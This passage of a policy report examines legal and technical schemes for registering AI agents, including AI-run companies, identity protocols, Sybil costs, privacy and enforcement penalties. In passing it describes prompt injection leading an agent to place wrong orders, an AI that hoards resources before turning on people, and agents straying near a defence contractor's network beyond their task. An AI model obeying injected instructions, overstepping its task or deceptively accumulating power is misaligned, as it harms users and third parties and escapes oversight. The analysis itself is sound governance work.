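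The AI would also have to benefit from keeping the assets. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differed from the AI's could take the money out as dividends and wind the company up. They suggest that owners might instead let AIs use some assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If owners don't do this, an AI with private goals has less to lose from a lawsuit. An instance that will run for only twenty minutes may have little reason to care about a lawsuit.

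Selection rewards companies that keep their resources, whether through good conduct or undetected fraud. It also works only after some companies have failed, when their victims have already been harmed. Incentives and selection would probably make long-lived, well-funded A-corps more coherent, but they are not a general solution to thick identity.

### Three objections to giving AIs a company

One objection is that the proposal treats AIs as persons. Penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties require only goal-directed behaviour. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins, and they have built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Their reply shows that the scheme doesn't depend on consciousness, but it leaves open how reliably a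 deployed agent in the middle of a task would notice a distant lawsuit and weigh it against finishing.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well for years while building up resources, then turn on people once it has enough power. The paper proposing A-corps answers that their assets would at least be visible, that courts could confiscate them, and that a lawful route to wealth would make going rogue less attractive. It also predicts that other A-corps would defend a legal order from which they profit. These points may hold for an agent that is still weak enough to need the law's protection, but they are much less convincing for one that waits until confiscation no longer works. The paper concedes that A-corps alone cannot solve the whole problem.

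The third objection is that if A-corps succeed, AIs could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. The comparison is fair, but they assume that voters could still impose those taxes after AI-run companies had become rich enough to influence politics, which is the point in dispute.

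The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related criticism of an Argentine bill for "Automated Companies", which the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. He warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The bill would require such companies to declare their automation in their charters and put "Automatizada" in their names. Their assets would be liable for harm done by their agents. In their blog post, Arbel and colleagues complain that the bill leaves out the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim entitled to sue might never discover which company was responsible. They are right that registration answers part of Harari's criticism, because it would make AI-run companies easier to find, but it would do little to limit their power.

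Delaware has proposed a more cautious version. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage day to day for a single member, either a person or an organisation. The company would have to log its activities, and the member would have to keep it adequately funded. A member who failed to do so, or who used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, would lose protection from its debts. A committee would admit each company to a 30-month trial, officials could suspend it, and banking would be prohibited.

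Both writers have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership behind it. Still, such a trial could test whether capital requirements and logs work before a legislature relies on them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

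### Registering agents without making them companies' managers

The tiered scheme in *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) also borrows from company law, but it would register agents themselves. Full registration is the tier above basic registration and the tier that brings legal protections. It would require a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available to meet claims. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, would maintain the arrangement. The registrant would also adopt a contract that both people and software can read, with terms for resolving disputes.

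Limited liability is the main incentive to register, and courts could withdraw it from those who abuse it. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents. Demand for insurance would then bring in more registrants without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues are more sceptical of voluntary schemes. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to choose a registered one, and a buyer of illegal goods may prefer an untraceable agent.

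Limited liability would probably attract individuals and small firms with savings to protect. Large companies can already limit their losses by putting a risky business in a subsidiary. A fraudster, or a hobbyist with no assets, gains little from it. Werbach's scheme could therefore produce a useful register of fairly responsible operators while leaving out the agents that a bar is meant to stop. The number of entries would depend on whether each copy counted as a new agent in his registry.

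*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, explicitly addresses how to handle copies. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture treats an agent as a legal object, closer to registered property than to a company, and ties it to an identified person or organisation. Signed legal instruments, in a form that software can evaluate, set out what the agent may do. A system called a legal interlock checks each act against these instruments beforehand and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a human.

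Each copy receives a "child entry" under the original, with powers no wider than its parent's. The original's interlock would not pass on messages for a copy without an entry, and cancelling the original's authority would also cancel its copies' authority. The architecture also sets limits for the whole group. If the original Claude could spend $100 and gave each of its seventeen copies the same allowance, the group could spend $1,800 without any member breaking its own limit. A group ceiling of $100 would prevent this.

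For the household, this design would mean one parent entry and seventeen child entries. The outside services would have their own entries, and contracts would settle in advance who pays for what. Those contracts could not bind the defence contractor, who never signed one and would have to rely on ordinary law. The architecture is untested at this scale, and its designers are still planning a simulation to compare ways of governing a group of copies.

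### Small and short-lived agents

The choice of unit also determines whether a registry can afford to ignore trivial agents. The table applies each option to the network case.

| Registered unit | Entries in the network case | Where a claim leads first | Effect on small or short-lived agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | At least three | The developer | Covered if they run on a registered model |
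| Product | About five | The provider | Covered within a product; home-made agents may escape |
| Instance | Eighteen Claudes, plus every GPT-7 and Qwen instance | Whoever registered the instance, if the entry names anyone | Each needs an entry unless exempt |
| Operator | One for the householder, plus one for each outside operator | The operator | Covered without separate entries |
| A-corp | One for the household's assistant, plus one for each outside service | The company's assets, then sometimes its owner | Covered if they act under the company's key |
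| Agent with child entries | One parent and seventeen children, plus the outside agents | The person or organisation tied to the parent | Each copy needs a child entry, however briefly it runs |

Few people would want to register a program that checks the weather once, but an exemption for small agents would be easy to evade if its threshold applied to each instance separately. If agents spending less than $100 were exempt, an operator could split a $10,000 purchase among 101 copies spending about $99 each. An exemption for agents that run for less than an hour would have covered every agent in the twenty-minute network job, including any that broke in.

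Adding up the activity of all an operator's agents would close the first loophole. The law could exempt a household whose agents together spend very little, and require registration once their combined spending passed a limit. A spending limit would still miss harm that involves no spending, such as an agent entering a default password. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their mandate that covers finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, along with activities that put strangers at risk, such as driving. This seems a better basis for exemptions than an agent's size or lifespan, but it has limits too. The Qwen agents set out to improve a home connection and ended up near a defence contractor's network.

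Registration fees, like a rule that counts operators or companies, would encourage a single entry covering many copies. At a hypothetical $50 per entry, registering the original Claude and its copies separately would cost $900, while registering a single A-corp would cost $50. Arbel and colleagues expect such fees, along with the need to put capital into each company, to discourage people from forming an A-corp for every instance. Someone with one small agent would face the same costs, so a cheap operator registration, with copies listed under it, would probably suit households better than a company for each assistant.

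## How does an agent prove that it is registered?

A registered agent signs its requests with a private key, and the service it contacts checks the signature against a public key vouched for by a party the service trusts. Several protocols for this exist as drafts or voluntary standards. They differ most in who issues identities and whether anyone can revoke them.

### One purchase, step by step

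*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sets out one of the most detailed procedures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose the agent buying a printer for under £150 is enrolled in the Agent Identity Registry System (AIRS) and the shop accepts AIRS credentials. The time limits below come from the October 2026 version, and the delays are rough estimates for ordinary computers and connections.

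1. The operator's computer creates a key pair. It can store the private key in an ordinary file, or a security chip can create the key and never release it. Software needs less than a second for this, while a chip may need several.

2. The agent sends its public key to a registrar, a company that checks new entries. If a chip holds the private key, the agent also sends the manufacturer's certificate for the chip. The registrar replies with a random number, which the agent signs to show that it controls the private key. The registry then allocates a permanent identifier in the form id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. An automatic check takes a few seconds, but a registrar that also examined a company's papers might need days.

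3. Shortly before the purchase, the agent signs another random number and receives an access token from the registrar. The token is a short signed text that contains the registrar's address, the agent's identifier and public key, the shop's address, and the times of issue and expiry. Drake suggests a lifetime of five minutes. Getting the token takes perhaps 0.3 seconds.

4. The agent sends its order with the token attached. It signs the full web address, the token, the time, a random number it will not use again, and a digest of the order, which is a short code computed from the order's text. If somebody changed one printer to forty on the way, the digest would no longer match. Signing takes about a millisecond in software and up to a few tenths of a second in a chip.

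5. The shop looks up the identifier in the registry to find out which registrar currently vouches for the agent. It then fetches that registrar's public key and checks the token. The lookup matters because a fraudster could set up a server, call it a registrar and sign tokens that look perfectly valid. Once the token passes, the shop uses the agent's public key inside it to check the signature on the order. The lookups may take half a second the first time and less once the shop has stored the registrar's key.

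6. The shop confirms that the token names this shop and hasn't expired, that the signature is no more than about 60 seconds old, and that it hasn't seen the random number before. These tests take a few milliseconds and stop a thief from copying a signed order and sending it again.

7. The shop accepts the order or returns error 401, the standard web code for failed authentication.

After enrolment, the whole check adds about a second to the first purchase. The shop would need separate proof that the agent may spend £150, because an AIRS token contains no spending authority.

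Cancelling a credential may not take effect immediately. Suppose the registrar issues a five-minute token at 12:00 and the operator disables the agent's key at 12:01. A shop that relies on the token alone will keep accepting the agent until 12:05, and an agent that sends ten requests a second could make 2,400 in those four minutes. The shop can close the gap by asking the registrar about every order, but this slows each purchase and reveals it to the registrar.

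### What a valid signature proves

A signature proves less than the word "registered" suggests. Meunier and Major (2026) state in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, their protocol for signing bots' web requests, that a valid signature shows that someone who holds a particular key signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

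The agent's key also doesn't show which model is running. An operator could register an agent that uses a carefully tested model and switch to a cheaper one the next day without changing the key. Developers often publish a model card, a document describing a model's training and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

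A signature does not prove that an agent is behaving well, even if it has behaved well before. A web page can contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's, an attack called prompt injection. The agent may then order the wrong goods and still sign the order correctly.

Security chips solve only part of the problem of stolen keys. A thief can't copy a key out of a well-made chip, but malicious software on the same computer can use the chip to sign. An operator can also lend a USB security key to someone else. Investigators using the registry would then find the registered operator, not the borrower. That may be acceptable if the law holds operators responsible for any use of their keys, since they would have a reason not to lend them.

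### Signing web requests without a registry

The protocol with the strongest industry backing has no registry. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. Meunier (2025) announced two drafts that applied this method to bots, and an IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has since taken over the work. Meunier works for Cloudflare, and his co-author Major works for Google.

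Websites now tend to recognise well-behaved bots by a name in the request or by their IP addresses. Anyone can copy the name, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents its machines to many customers, so it is weak evidence of who sent the request. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its public keys at a web address, signs each request and includes that web address in it. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then admit, slow down or block whoever uses that web address. An operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the web address stays the same.

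Sites don't need to make arrangements with operators beforehand, so the system is easy to adopt, but anybody can join. An operator whose address is blocked can publish keys at another one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A government could use the protocol to bar unregistered agents by publishing a list of registered addresses and requiring sites to refuse every other agent. Sites would then use the signature to verify an agent's address and the list to check that the address is registered.

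*Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026), a companion draft, would give operators a standard format for describing their agents. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the working group was due to submit its specifications for final approval by 30 April 2026, but the September draft of the main protocol had not reached that stage.

The technology is more mature inside a company. Otsuka and colleagues rate a system called SPIFFE as ready for production. SPIFFE checks where and how a program is running, then issues it a short-lived certificate. It suits an organisation that wants to bar unknown agents from its own network.

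### Showing on whose behalf an agent acts

The printer shop may also want to know that the customer authorised the purchase, which a delegation token can show. Most of these tokens build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give one app limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. A token can identify the customer who granted the authority and, in a separate "act" field, the agent using it. It could also contain the £150 limit.

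If the agent passes some of this authority to a sub-agent, it should be able to narrow the permission but never widen it. It might let a delivery agent spend £10, but not £200. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well but cannot check a longer chain, and that no deployed standard fills the gap. Asking a person to approve each handover would be safer, but they doubt that people could keep pace with agents. A shop can therefore check that the customer authorised her agent much more easily than it can check the fourth agent in a chain.

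*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build message limits into the cryptography. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. For a limit of three messages, an agent picks a secret number *s₀* and hashes it three times in a row to produce *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃*. The agent's owner signs *s₃*. The agent then reveals *s₂* with its first message, *s₁* with its second and *s₀* with its third, which leaves it no value to reveal with a fourth. The recipient hashes each value to confirm that it produces the previously revealed one or, for the first message, the signed *s₃*.

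The method limits how many messages an agent sends but not what they request, so one permitted message could still order forty printers. A delegation token also doesn't replace registration, because it can show that a customer authorised an agent even if no registry has a record of either.

### Who can cancel an identity

Under China's voluntary GB/Z 185-2026 standards, central service providers manage agents' identities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology describes a hierarchical code that is unique to each agent. Since a provider can suspend or revoke a registration, it could in principle shut an agent out of every service that checks the code. This is well suited to barring unregistered agents, but it also gives the provider considerable power over anyone who depends on an agent.

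Drake takes almost the opposite view. Under AIRS, only the agent can retire its identity, using its own keys. A regulator could not strike a single offender off the register, whereas the FTC could under Senator Warner's draft. The governing body can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but that affects every agent the registrar serves, and each can move to another registrar. Individual shops may still refuse an agent.

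AIRS also doesn't require an agent to have a human operator. Its central record may not include an operator's contact details, although a registrar can keep them separately. A shop can therefore use AIRS to confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last month without learning who is responsible for it. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, this is closer to thick identity than thin. A rule that requires an accountable operator would need an additional credential.

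The design changed a good deal during 2026. In the April version, Drake claimed that creating *N* identities would require *N* physical devices, making large-scale fraud too expensive. The claim was too broad even then, because that version accepted keys stored in ordinary software and in virtual security chips, which a cloud company can create at will. It also allowed several registries, so one device might have obtained an identity from each.

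The October version makes the claim only for TPMs, the security chips in many computers, and for smart cards or USB security keys. A single worldwide registry would reject any attempt to enrol a device as a second agent. One TPM can hold several keys that its manufacturer has certified, so a registrar that accepted any of them could give the same chip several identities. Drake also closed this loophole by requiring every registrar to base the identity on the same key.

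These changes make the design more credible, but it is still one man's proposal. Drake runs the registrar 1id.com, which is in beta, and both services he lists as accepting its credentials are his own. The new TPM check isn't in the working registrar yet, and he had tried it only as a proof of concept on four chips. He also changed the draft's intended status from a proposed standard to an experiment.

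Hardware identities may also become insecure over time. Avizheh and colleagues cite a draft NIST plan to phase out RSA and other common signature methods from 2030 and retire them by 2035, because quantum computers could eventually break them. AIRS's TPM identities depend on RSA keys that manufacturers certify. Drake does not claim that current hardware would resist quantum attacks, but he lets an agent keep its identifier when it moves to a new device. A country that adopted such a scheme now would probably have to ask operators to buy new hardware within about a decade.

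The blockchain standard ERC-8004 removes the need for a central office. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its three registries, which cover agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. These give strangers a shared place to look up an agent, but the reputation registry is useful only if the people leaving ratings are honest and independent of one another. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 blockchain standards directly concerned with AI agents had reached final status. They caution that developers often deploy standards that are still drafts, so the number of final standards may understate actual use. They name only one project, PAN Network, that explicitly implements ERC-8004.

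### NIST has asked questions but not set a standard

Companies do not yet have official American guidance on agent identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper that consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or expire with each task, whether companies should tie it to particular hardware, what would count as strong authentication, and how to issue, update and revoke keys.

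NIST took comments on its paper (NIST, 2026) until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's notice for a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It also plans a demonstration project.

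The number of responses suggests that companies want guidance, but NIST focused its questions on agents inside enterprises, where an employer already controls the network. A public registry must handle agents from people and companies it doesn't already know. NIST seems to be at an early stage of the work on public protocols that Warner's draft would assign to it.

### The cost of 10,000 false agents

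In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. A fraudster might use 10,000 agents to claim 10,000 free trials, to praise a bad product or to keep returning after a shop blocks one of them. Signatures don't prevent this, because a computer can create 10,000 valid key pairs in minutes. The usual remedy is to require money or effort for each identity.

The table compares five possible requirements. Apart from the computing charge for a blockchain account, every price is an assumption chosen for the example.

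| Requirement for each agent | Assumed cost of one | Cost of 10,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key pair in software | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A script can create them |
| A programmable blockchain account | $1.14 | About $11,400 | The price moves with the network's fees |
| A USB security key | $30 | $300,000 | A dishonest registrar can invent devices |
| A returnable deposit | $50 | $500,000 tied up | The fraudster gets it back if nobody notices |
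| A different verified human | $20 paid to a volunteer | $200,000 | Poor or careless people may sell their names |

The blockchain figure is based on the cost of creating one common kind of account on the Ethereum network. Xia and colleagues report that this uses 381,489 units of gas, the network's measure of computing work, which is about 18 times as much as a simple payment uses. At an assumed price of one billionth of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, creating the account costs $1.14. Registering under ERC-8004 is a separate operation and may cost more or less.

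A deposit may be among the cheapest options for a fraudster, even though it looks like the most expensive. If the fraudster gets the whole $500,000 back after a month, the deposit costs only the lost interest, about $2,100 at 5% a year. It is a serious deterrent only if somebody detects the fraud and has the power to keep the money. Werbach's surety bond has the same limitation.

How high these costs must be depends on what each identity can earn. If a free trial is worth $5, 10,000 trials bring in $50,000, and nobody would spend $300,000 on security keys to get them. But if the same keys could claim a different trial every month, the fraud would recover the cost of the keys after six months. Shops therefore have to make false agents expensive and also block them quickly.

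Under AIRS, a device that has backed one identity can never back another, which makes blocking a more severe penalty. The rule also affects honest people, such as somebody who buys a second-hand computer that its last owner enrolled. The buyer can't use its chip to enrol their own agent, and would have to buy a separate security key or accept a lower tier.

A device requirement also depends on registrars being honest and secure. Drake acknowledges that the central registry would catch a device that appeared twice but not one that a registrar had made up. A determined fraudster could therefore get 10,000 identities by bribing or hacking the weakest registrar, which could cost far less than $300,000.

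Many agents run on rented cloud machines whose security chips are virtual. AIRS puts these chips in a lower tier because the cloud company could create any number of them. A strict device rule would favour agents on home computers over those in data centres, unless operators attached physical keys to the servers. But Drake lets one identity cover many running programs, so a company with thousands of instances might need only a few devices.

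Counting humans avoids the hardware problem, but it works only with a limit on agents per person, such as the one in Estonia's bill. Otherwise, one verified person could register all 10,000 agents.

The number of agents may matter less if the rule's main purpose is to find someone responsible. If all 10,000 entries lead to the same verified operator, a shop can block or sue that operator once. The costs in the table matter most when the registry doesn't verify operators, or when a service gives every agent its own vote, rating or free trial.

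### Privacy and central logs

An agent that identifies itself at every site it visits can reveal a lot about its user. AIRS gives each agent one permanent identifier, so a printer shop, a pharmacy and a recruitment site could compare their records, discover that the same household's agent had visited all three, and build a profile of the household without knowing its name. Drake accepts that the identifier makes an agent's activities easy to link and may expose information about its user.

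Every AIRS token names the shop it is for, so the registrar that issues it can see where the agent is about to buy, though not what. Drake doesn't require a central log of agents' activities and tells registrars to keep only the records they need, but the system's cryptography can't enforce that instruction. MAGIQ has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the company running the registry follows the protocol but might still work out which users' agents deal with one another.

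Web Bot Auth can reveal less about customers. If an AI company signs all its agents' requests with its own key, the shop learns which company sent the request but not which of its users asked for the printer. This protects honest customers' privacy, but a shop with a complaint has to rely on the company to identify the user.

A registry could instead use pseudonyms, as in the design by Hadfield and colleagues, and legislators could require a court order before the registry traced a pseudonym to an operator. The shop would show the court the signed purchase order and the agent's identifier, and the court would direct the registrar to name the operator. This would work only if the registrar had verified the operator's name beforehand. AIRS leaves registrars free not to collect names, so a registrar might have no name to give the court.

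Pseudonyms protect people better if the agent uses a different one at each shop, because the shops then can't match their records. But this also makes it harder to stop an agent that causes trouble in several places, like the one that spams forums in Chan and colleagues' example. The agent would look different to each forum, and only the registrar could connect the complaints. A reasonable compromise might be for the registrar to accept complaints under any pseudonym and suspend the agent without telling the forums who runs it, though the registrar itself would still know a great deal.

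That knowledge is the basis for the objection that registration would become a surveillance tool. A government that wanted to follow a journalist could order the registrar to hand over the token records of the journalist's agent. In April, Drake called his registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department", but unlike a birth certificate office, it can tell which shops an agent visits. Faster revocation makes the problem worse because it requires more frequent checks with the registrar. With five-minute tokens, the registrar sees at most one token request every five minutes for an agent that stays at one shop. If the shop confirms every order with the registrar, the registrar knows when each order is placed.

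Shops could reduce the problem by downloading a list of cancelled credentials every few minutes and checking it themselves, so that the registrar wouldn't learn which agent they were dealing with. The registrar would still know which shops had appeared in token requests, unless it issued tokens that didn't name a shop. A dishonest shop could then try to present such a token elsewhere. AIRS ties each token to the agent's key, which should prevent this because the shop doesn't have the key. A law could therefore require tokens without shop names and short limits on how long registrars keep their records, though such tokens would be less secure if services checked them carelessly.

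Blockchain registries also raise the surveillance problem, because anyone can read a public ledger and its records are hard to delete. Xia and colleagues describe a newer proposal, ERC-8126, that uses zero-knowledge proofs to limit what agents disclose. Such a proof lets an agent show that a statement is true, for example that its operator has passed an identity check, without revealing the data behind it.

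## Who checks registration, and why would they turn an agent away?

An agent buying a printer may deal with a cloud company, an access provider, a website, a software repository and a payment firm. Any of them could ask for proof of registration, and checking a signature takes about a second, but hardly any do so today. Most earn money by letting the agent through, and a company that checks must be prepared to lose a customer if the agent turns out to be unregistered.

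### The checkpoints in the order an agent meets them

If an agent's operator rents the computer it runs on, the cloud provider knows who pays for the account, where the customer logs in from and how much computing power they use. The provider usually doesn't know whether the program on the machine is an agent, because providers generally promise not to look inside customers' machines. But it can refuse to open an account, and it can stop that copy of the agent completely by switching off the machine. Providers commonly ask a new customer for an email address and a payment card, and look further only after a failed payment or a complaint.

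If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the AI company is another checkpoint. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This check identifies developers but doesn't register their agents. An operator can avoid both checks by running a downloaded model on a computer at home.

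The access provider that connects the machine to the internet knows the subscriber's name and address. It can see which sites the machine contacts and how much data it sends, but encryption hides the requests, so an agent shopping for a printer looks much like a person doing the same. Access providers sometimes suspend subscribers whose computers send spam or attack others. They don't routinely look for agents, and suspending a subscriber over one unregistered agent would cut off everyone in the household. The provider might also pick the wrong household. In the network case that Arbel and colleagues imagine, the agents used the neighbours' connections.

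A website's operator sees more of what the agent does. The site receives every request, along with the visitor's internet address, the name its software provides and any signature. Most sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. In September 2026, Amazon used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay out of the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. But the file is only a request, and it identifies agents by name. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched that month, has no name to list. It shops through an ordinary browser, and Meta said that its browsing "will appear as your activity", meaning the user's.

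Many sites use a delivery network, a company that stores copies of their pages close to visitors and filters out attacks. Such a company can enforce robots.txt rules, which crawlers could otherwise ignore, on many sites at once. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which then served about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner let them in. The next month it introduced a list of "signed agents" that it recognises by their signatures. It also accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised traffic. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

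When an agent opens an account, the site can ask for an email address, a telephone number, a solved CAPTCHA or an identity document, and refuse anyone who doesn't provide it. This is useful against a fraudster who wants 10,000 free trials. It does little about an agent that shops for an existing customer, because the agent logs in to the customer's account instead of opening a new one.

An agent may also need software, which it can download from a repository, a public store of program code. Repositories usually let anyone download without an account, so they mostly control who may publish. GitHub's terms come close to thin identity. They forbid automated sign-ups but allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up and takes responsibility for what it does. GitHub doesn't normally check that the human exists. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials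 and used them to publish infected code on npm, a repository that GitHub owns. GitHub responded with plans for stricter logins and shorter-lived publishing credentials. These measures make credentials harder to steal and less useful to a thief, but they don't stop an unregistered agent from publishing under its own account.

At the checkout, the payment firm sees the amount, the shop and the card, and can decline the payment almost at once. The bank that issued the card has already verified the cardholder. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, both approve agents in advance and give shops a way to recognise them. These schemes are probably the nearest private equivalent to a register with a checkpoint, but an agent can bypass them by typing its user's card number into the payment page as a person would.

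The companies that know the most about an agent's operator tend to see little of what the agent does. A bank or cloud provider has the operator's name and address but sees only a payment or server activity. A website can watch an agent fill a shopping basket but may not know who runs it. A registry credential would link the agent's activity to its operator, if the website asked for it.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud computing

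Computing providers look like the best place for a compulsory check, since an agent can't run without a computer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. These companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned customer companies. Their records would have included names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

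The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. In January 2025 he revoked the other, a 2023 order by Joe Biden that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The department could presumably still finish the rule on identity checks, but for now the proposal is not binding.

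Even if the rule had been made final, it would have required providers to identify customers, not agents. A verified customer could have run one agent or a thousand, and the provider would have had no duty to ask how many. Providers would not have had to verify American customers, although they would have needed some way to tell them apart from foreign ones. The rule would still have helped investigators who had traced an agent to a rented machine, because the provider could have told them who was renting it.

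Arbel and colleagues suggest that sellers of computing power might come to prefer registered customers even without such a rule. If an A-corp, their proposed company for AI agents, didn't pay, the seller could go to court, a protection it would lack with an unregistered agent. This protection matters when the seller gives credit. A seller that takes payment in advance has little need of it, and an agent trying to hide would probably offer to pay in advance.

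### Refusing strangers by default

Most websites admit visitors they don't recognise unless something looks wrong. A bar on unregistered agents requires checkpoints to do the opposite and turn away any agent that hasn't proved it is registered.

Refusing unregistered agents by default works inside one organisation because the same people control the list and the network. A hospital that knows of 200 agents can block the 201st until somebody explains what it is for, and an employee whose agent stops working can ring the IT department and have it added that afternoon. The hospital itself also bears the consequences of its mistakes and benefits from its caution. The main difficulty is compiling the list.

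Suppose a shop on the open web, which depends on customers it doesn't know, has 100,000 human visitors a day. If its tests mistake 1% of them for agents, it turns away 1,000 people, many of whom will buy elsewhere. The shop bears all of that loss, but much of the benefit of blocking unregistered agents goes to other companies those agents would have troubled next. When a registry first opened, almost no agents would be on it, so the first shop to require registration would lose nearly all its agent customers to shops that didn't.

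Cloudflare was able to block AI crawlers by default because many site owners think crawlers cost them money and bring in few customers. Shopping agents bring orders, so sites have more reason to let them in. As a compromise, sites could check credentials only for consequential acts, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Amazon's robots.txt already divides its site roughly this way for crawlers it doesn't name. Search Engine Journal reports that the file allows those crawlers on product pages but disallows the cart, sign-in and account pages.

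### Why Arbel and colleagues don't trust the market

Some services would check registration even if the law didn't require it. Arbel and colleagues expect that in large transactions, a business may refuse to deal with an agent that seems unable to pay for any harm it causes. They give four reasons why voluntary checks won't be enough.

Many victims never chose to deal with the agent that harmed them. A person whose neighbour's drone falls through the roof, or whose face appears in a deepfake, had no transaction to refuse. Agents may also present forged credentials or falsely claim to belong to a company, and demanding verification achieves little unless somebody can detect and punish the lie. In other cases, the business dealing with the agent is complicit. A money launderer doesn't want a traceable agent, and a platform may willingly host whatever agents produce without checking who is behind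 them.

The last reason, wilful blindness, is probably the most common among ordinary businesses. Even a shop with nothing to hide may prefer not to check registration, because checking costs money, slows down sales and drives away agents that won't identify themselves. If it never checks, it can also say it didn't know an agent was unregistered.

Their remedy would require an agent to be registered, and to show its credentials, before it took any economically significant action. Businesses and platforms would have to verify those credentials, much as banks, hotels and notaries must identify their customers. As in Hadfield and colleagues' design, the business wouldn't normally learn the owner's name. Businesses that failed to verify might be held jointly liable, unregistered agents might be excluded from legitimate finance, and false credentials might carry civil and criminal penalties.

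The refusal duty works well against wilful blindness because businesses no longer benefit from not knowing whether an agent is registered. It helps less with complicit businesses, which will break this law as they break others, so the duty must also cover more respectable firms they depend on, such as their banks. It also doesn't directly protect the person under the falling drone, because no business was in a position to turn the agent away just before the drone hit the roof. But a business probably sold the agent its computing power or map data, and a duty on that seller might have kept the drone on the ground.

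### How large the penalty has to be

Arbel and colleagues say that penalties must outweigh the attraction of dealing anonymously, but they don't give a figure. The minimum penalty follows from the same reasoning as for an A-corp tempted by fraud. A service that cares only about money will refuse an unregistered agent when the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the profit from serving it.

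If a shop makes $2 on an order from an unregistered agent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $2,000 per transaction to deter the shop. A $500 fine would cost it an average of 50 cents an order, so it would still make $1.50 and keep accepting these orders.

The real minimum fine is higher because the shop also has to pay for checking. Say each check costs 10 cents and one agent in 100 is unregistered. The shop then spends $10 on checks to find one unregistered agent and loses $2 of profit by turning that agent away. Ignoring the law saves $12 per unregistered agent, and the fine has to exceed $12,000 to make complying worthwhile.

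Courts may be reluctant to impose a $2,000 fine over a printer. Regulators could make smaller fines effective by catching more offenders. Ignoring the cost of checks, a 1 in 20 chance of being caught would lower the minimum fine to $40. Regulators could send unregistered test agents to shops, as some authorities send teenagers to try to buy alcohol. A shop that never checks registration would fail its first test, so the law could then punish the shop's policy instead of one sale. If the shop earned $50,000 a year from unregistered agents and had a 1 in 10 chance of a test each year, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to deter it.

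Joint liability differs because the amount owed depends on the harm. If a shop lets in an unregistered agent that defrauds somebody, the victim can claim the loss from the shop as well as from the operator. Suppose that one such agent in 10,000 causes a $50,000 loss and that half the victims recover the money from the shop. The expected cost is $2.50 an order, so a shop making $2 an order would turn the agent away. If the typical loss were $10,000, the expected cost would be 50 cents and the shop would let the agent in. This difference seems sensible, because a business that sells printers would take fewer precautions than one that transfers money. But joint liability depends on the victim finding the shop and the shop having enough money to pay.

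Heavy penalties can also lead shops to turn away people, because a shop often can't be sure whether a visitor is an unregistered agent or a person with an unusual browser. Suppose the fine is $20,000 and the chance of being caught is still 1 in 1,000. Serving an unregistered agent then costs the shop $20 on average. Since 10% of $20 equals its $2 profit, the shop will turn away any visitor it thinks is more than 10% likely to be an unregistered agent. Up to nine in ten of the visitors it refuses could be human. Arbel and colleagues say their framework puts no new identification burden on people acting for themselves. That is true of the legal duty, but shops that fear the fine may ask people to identify themselves anyway.

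### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

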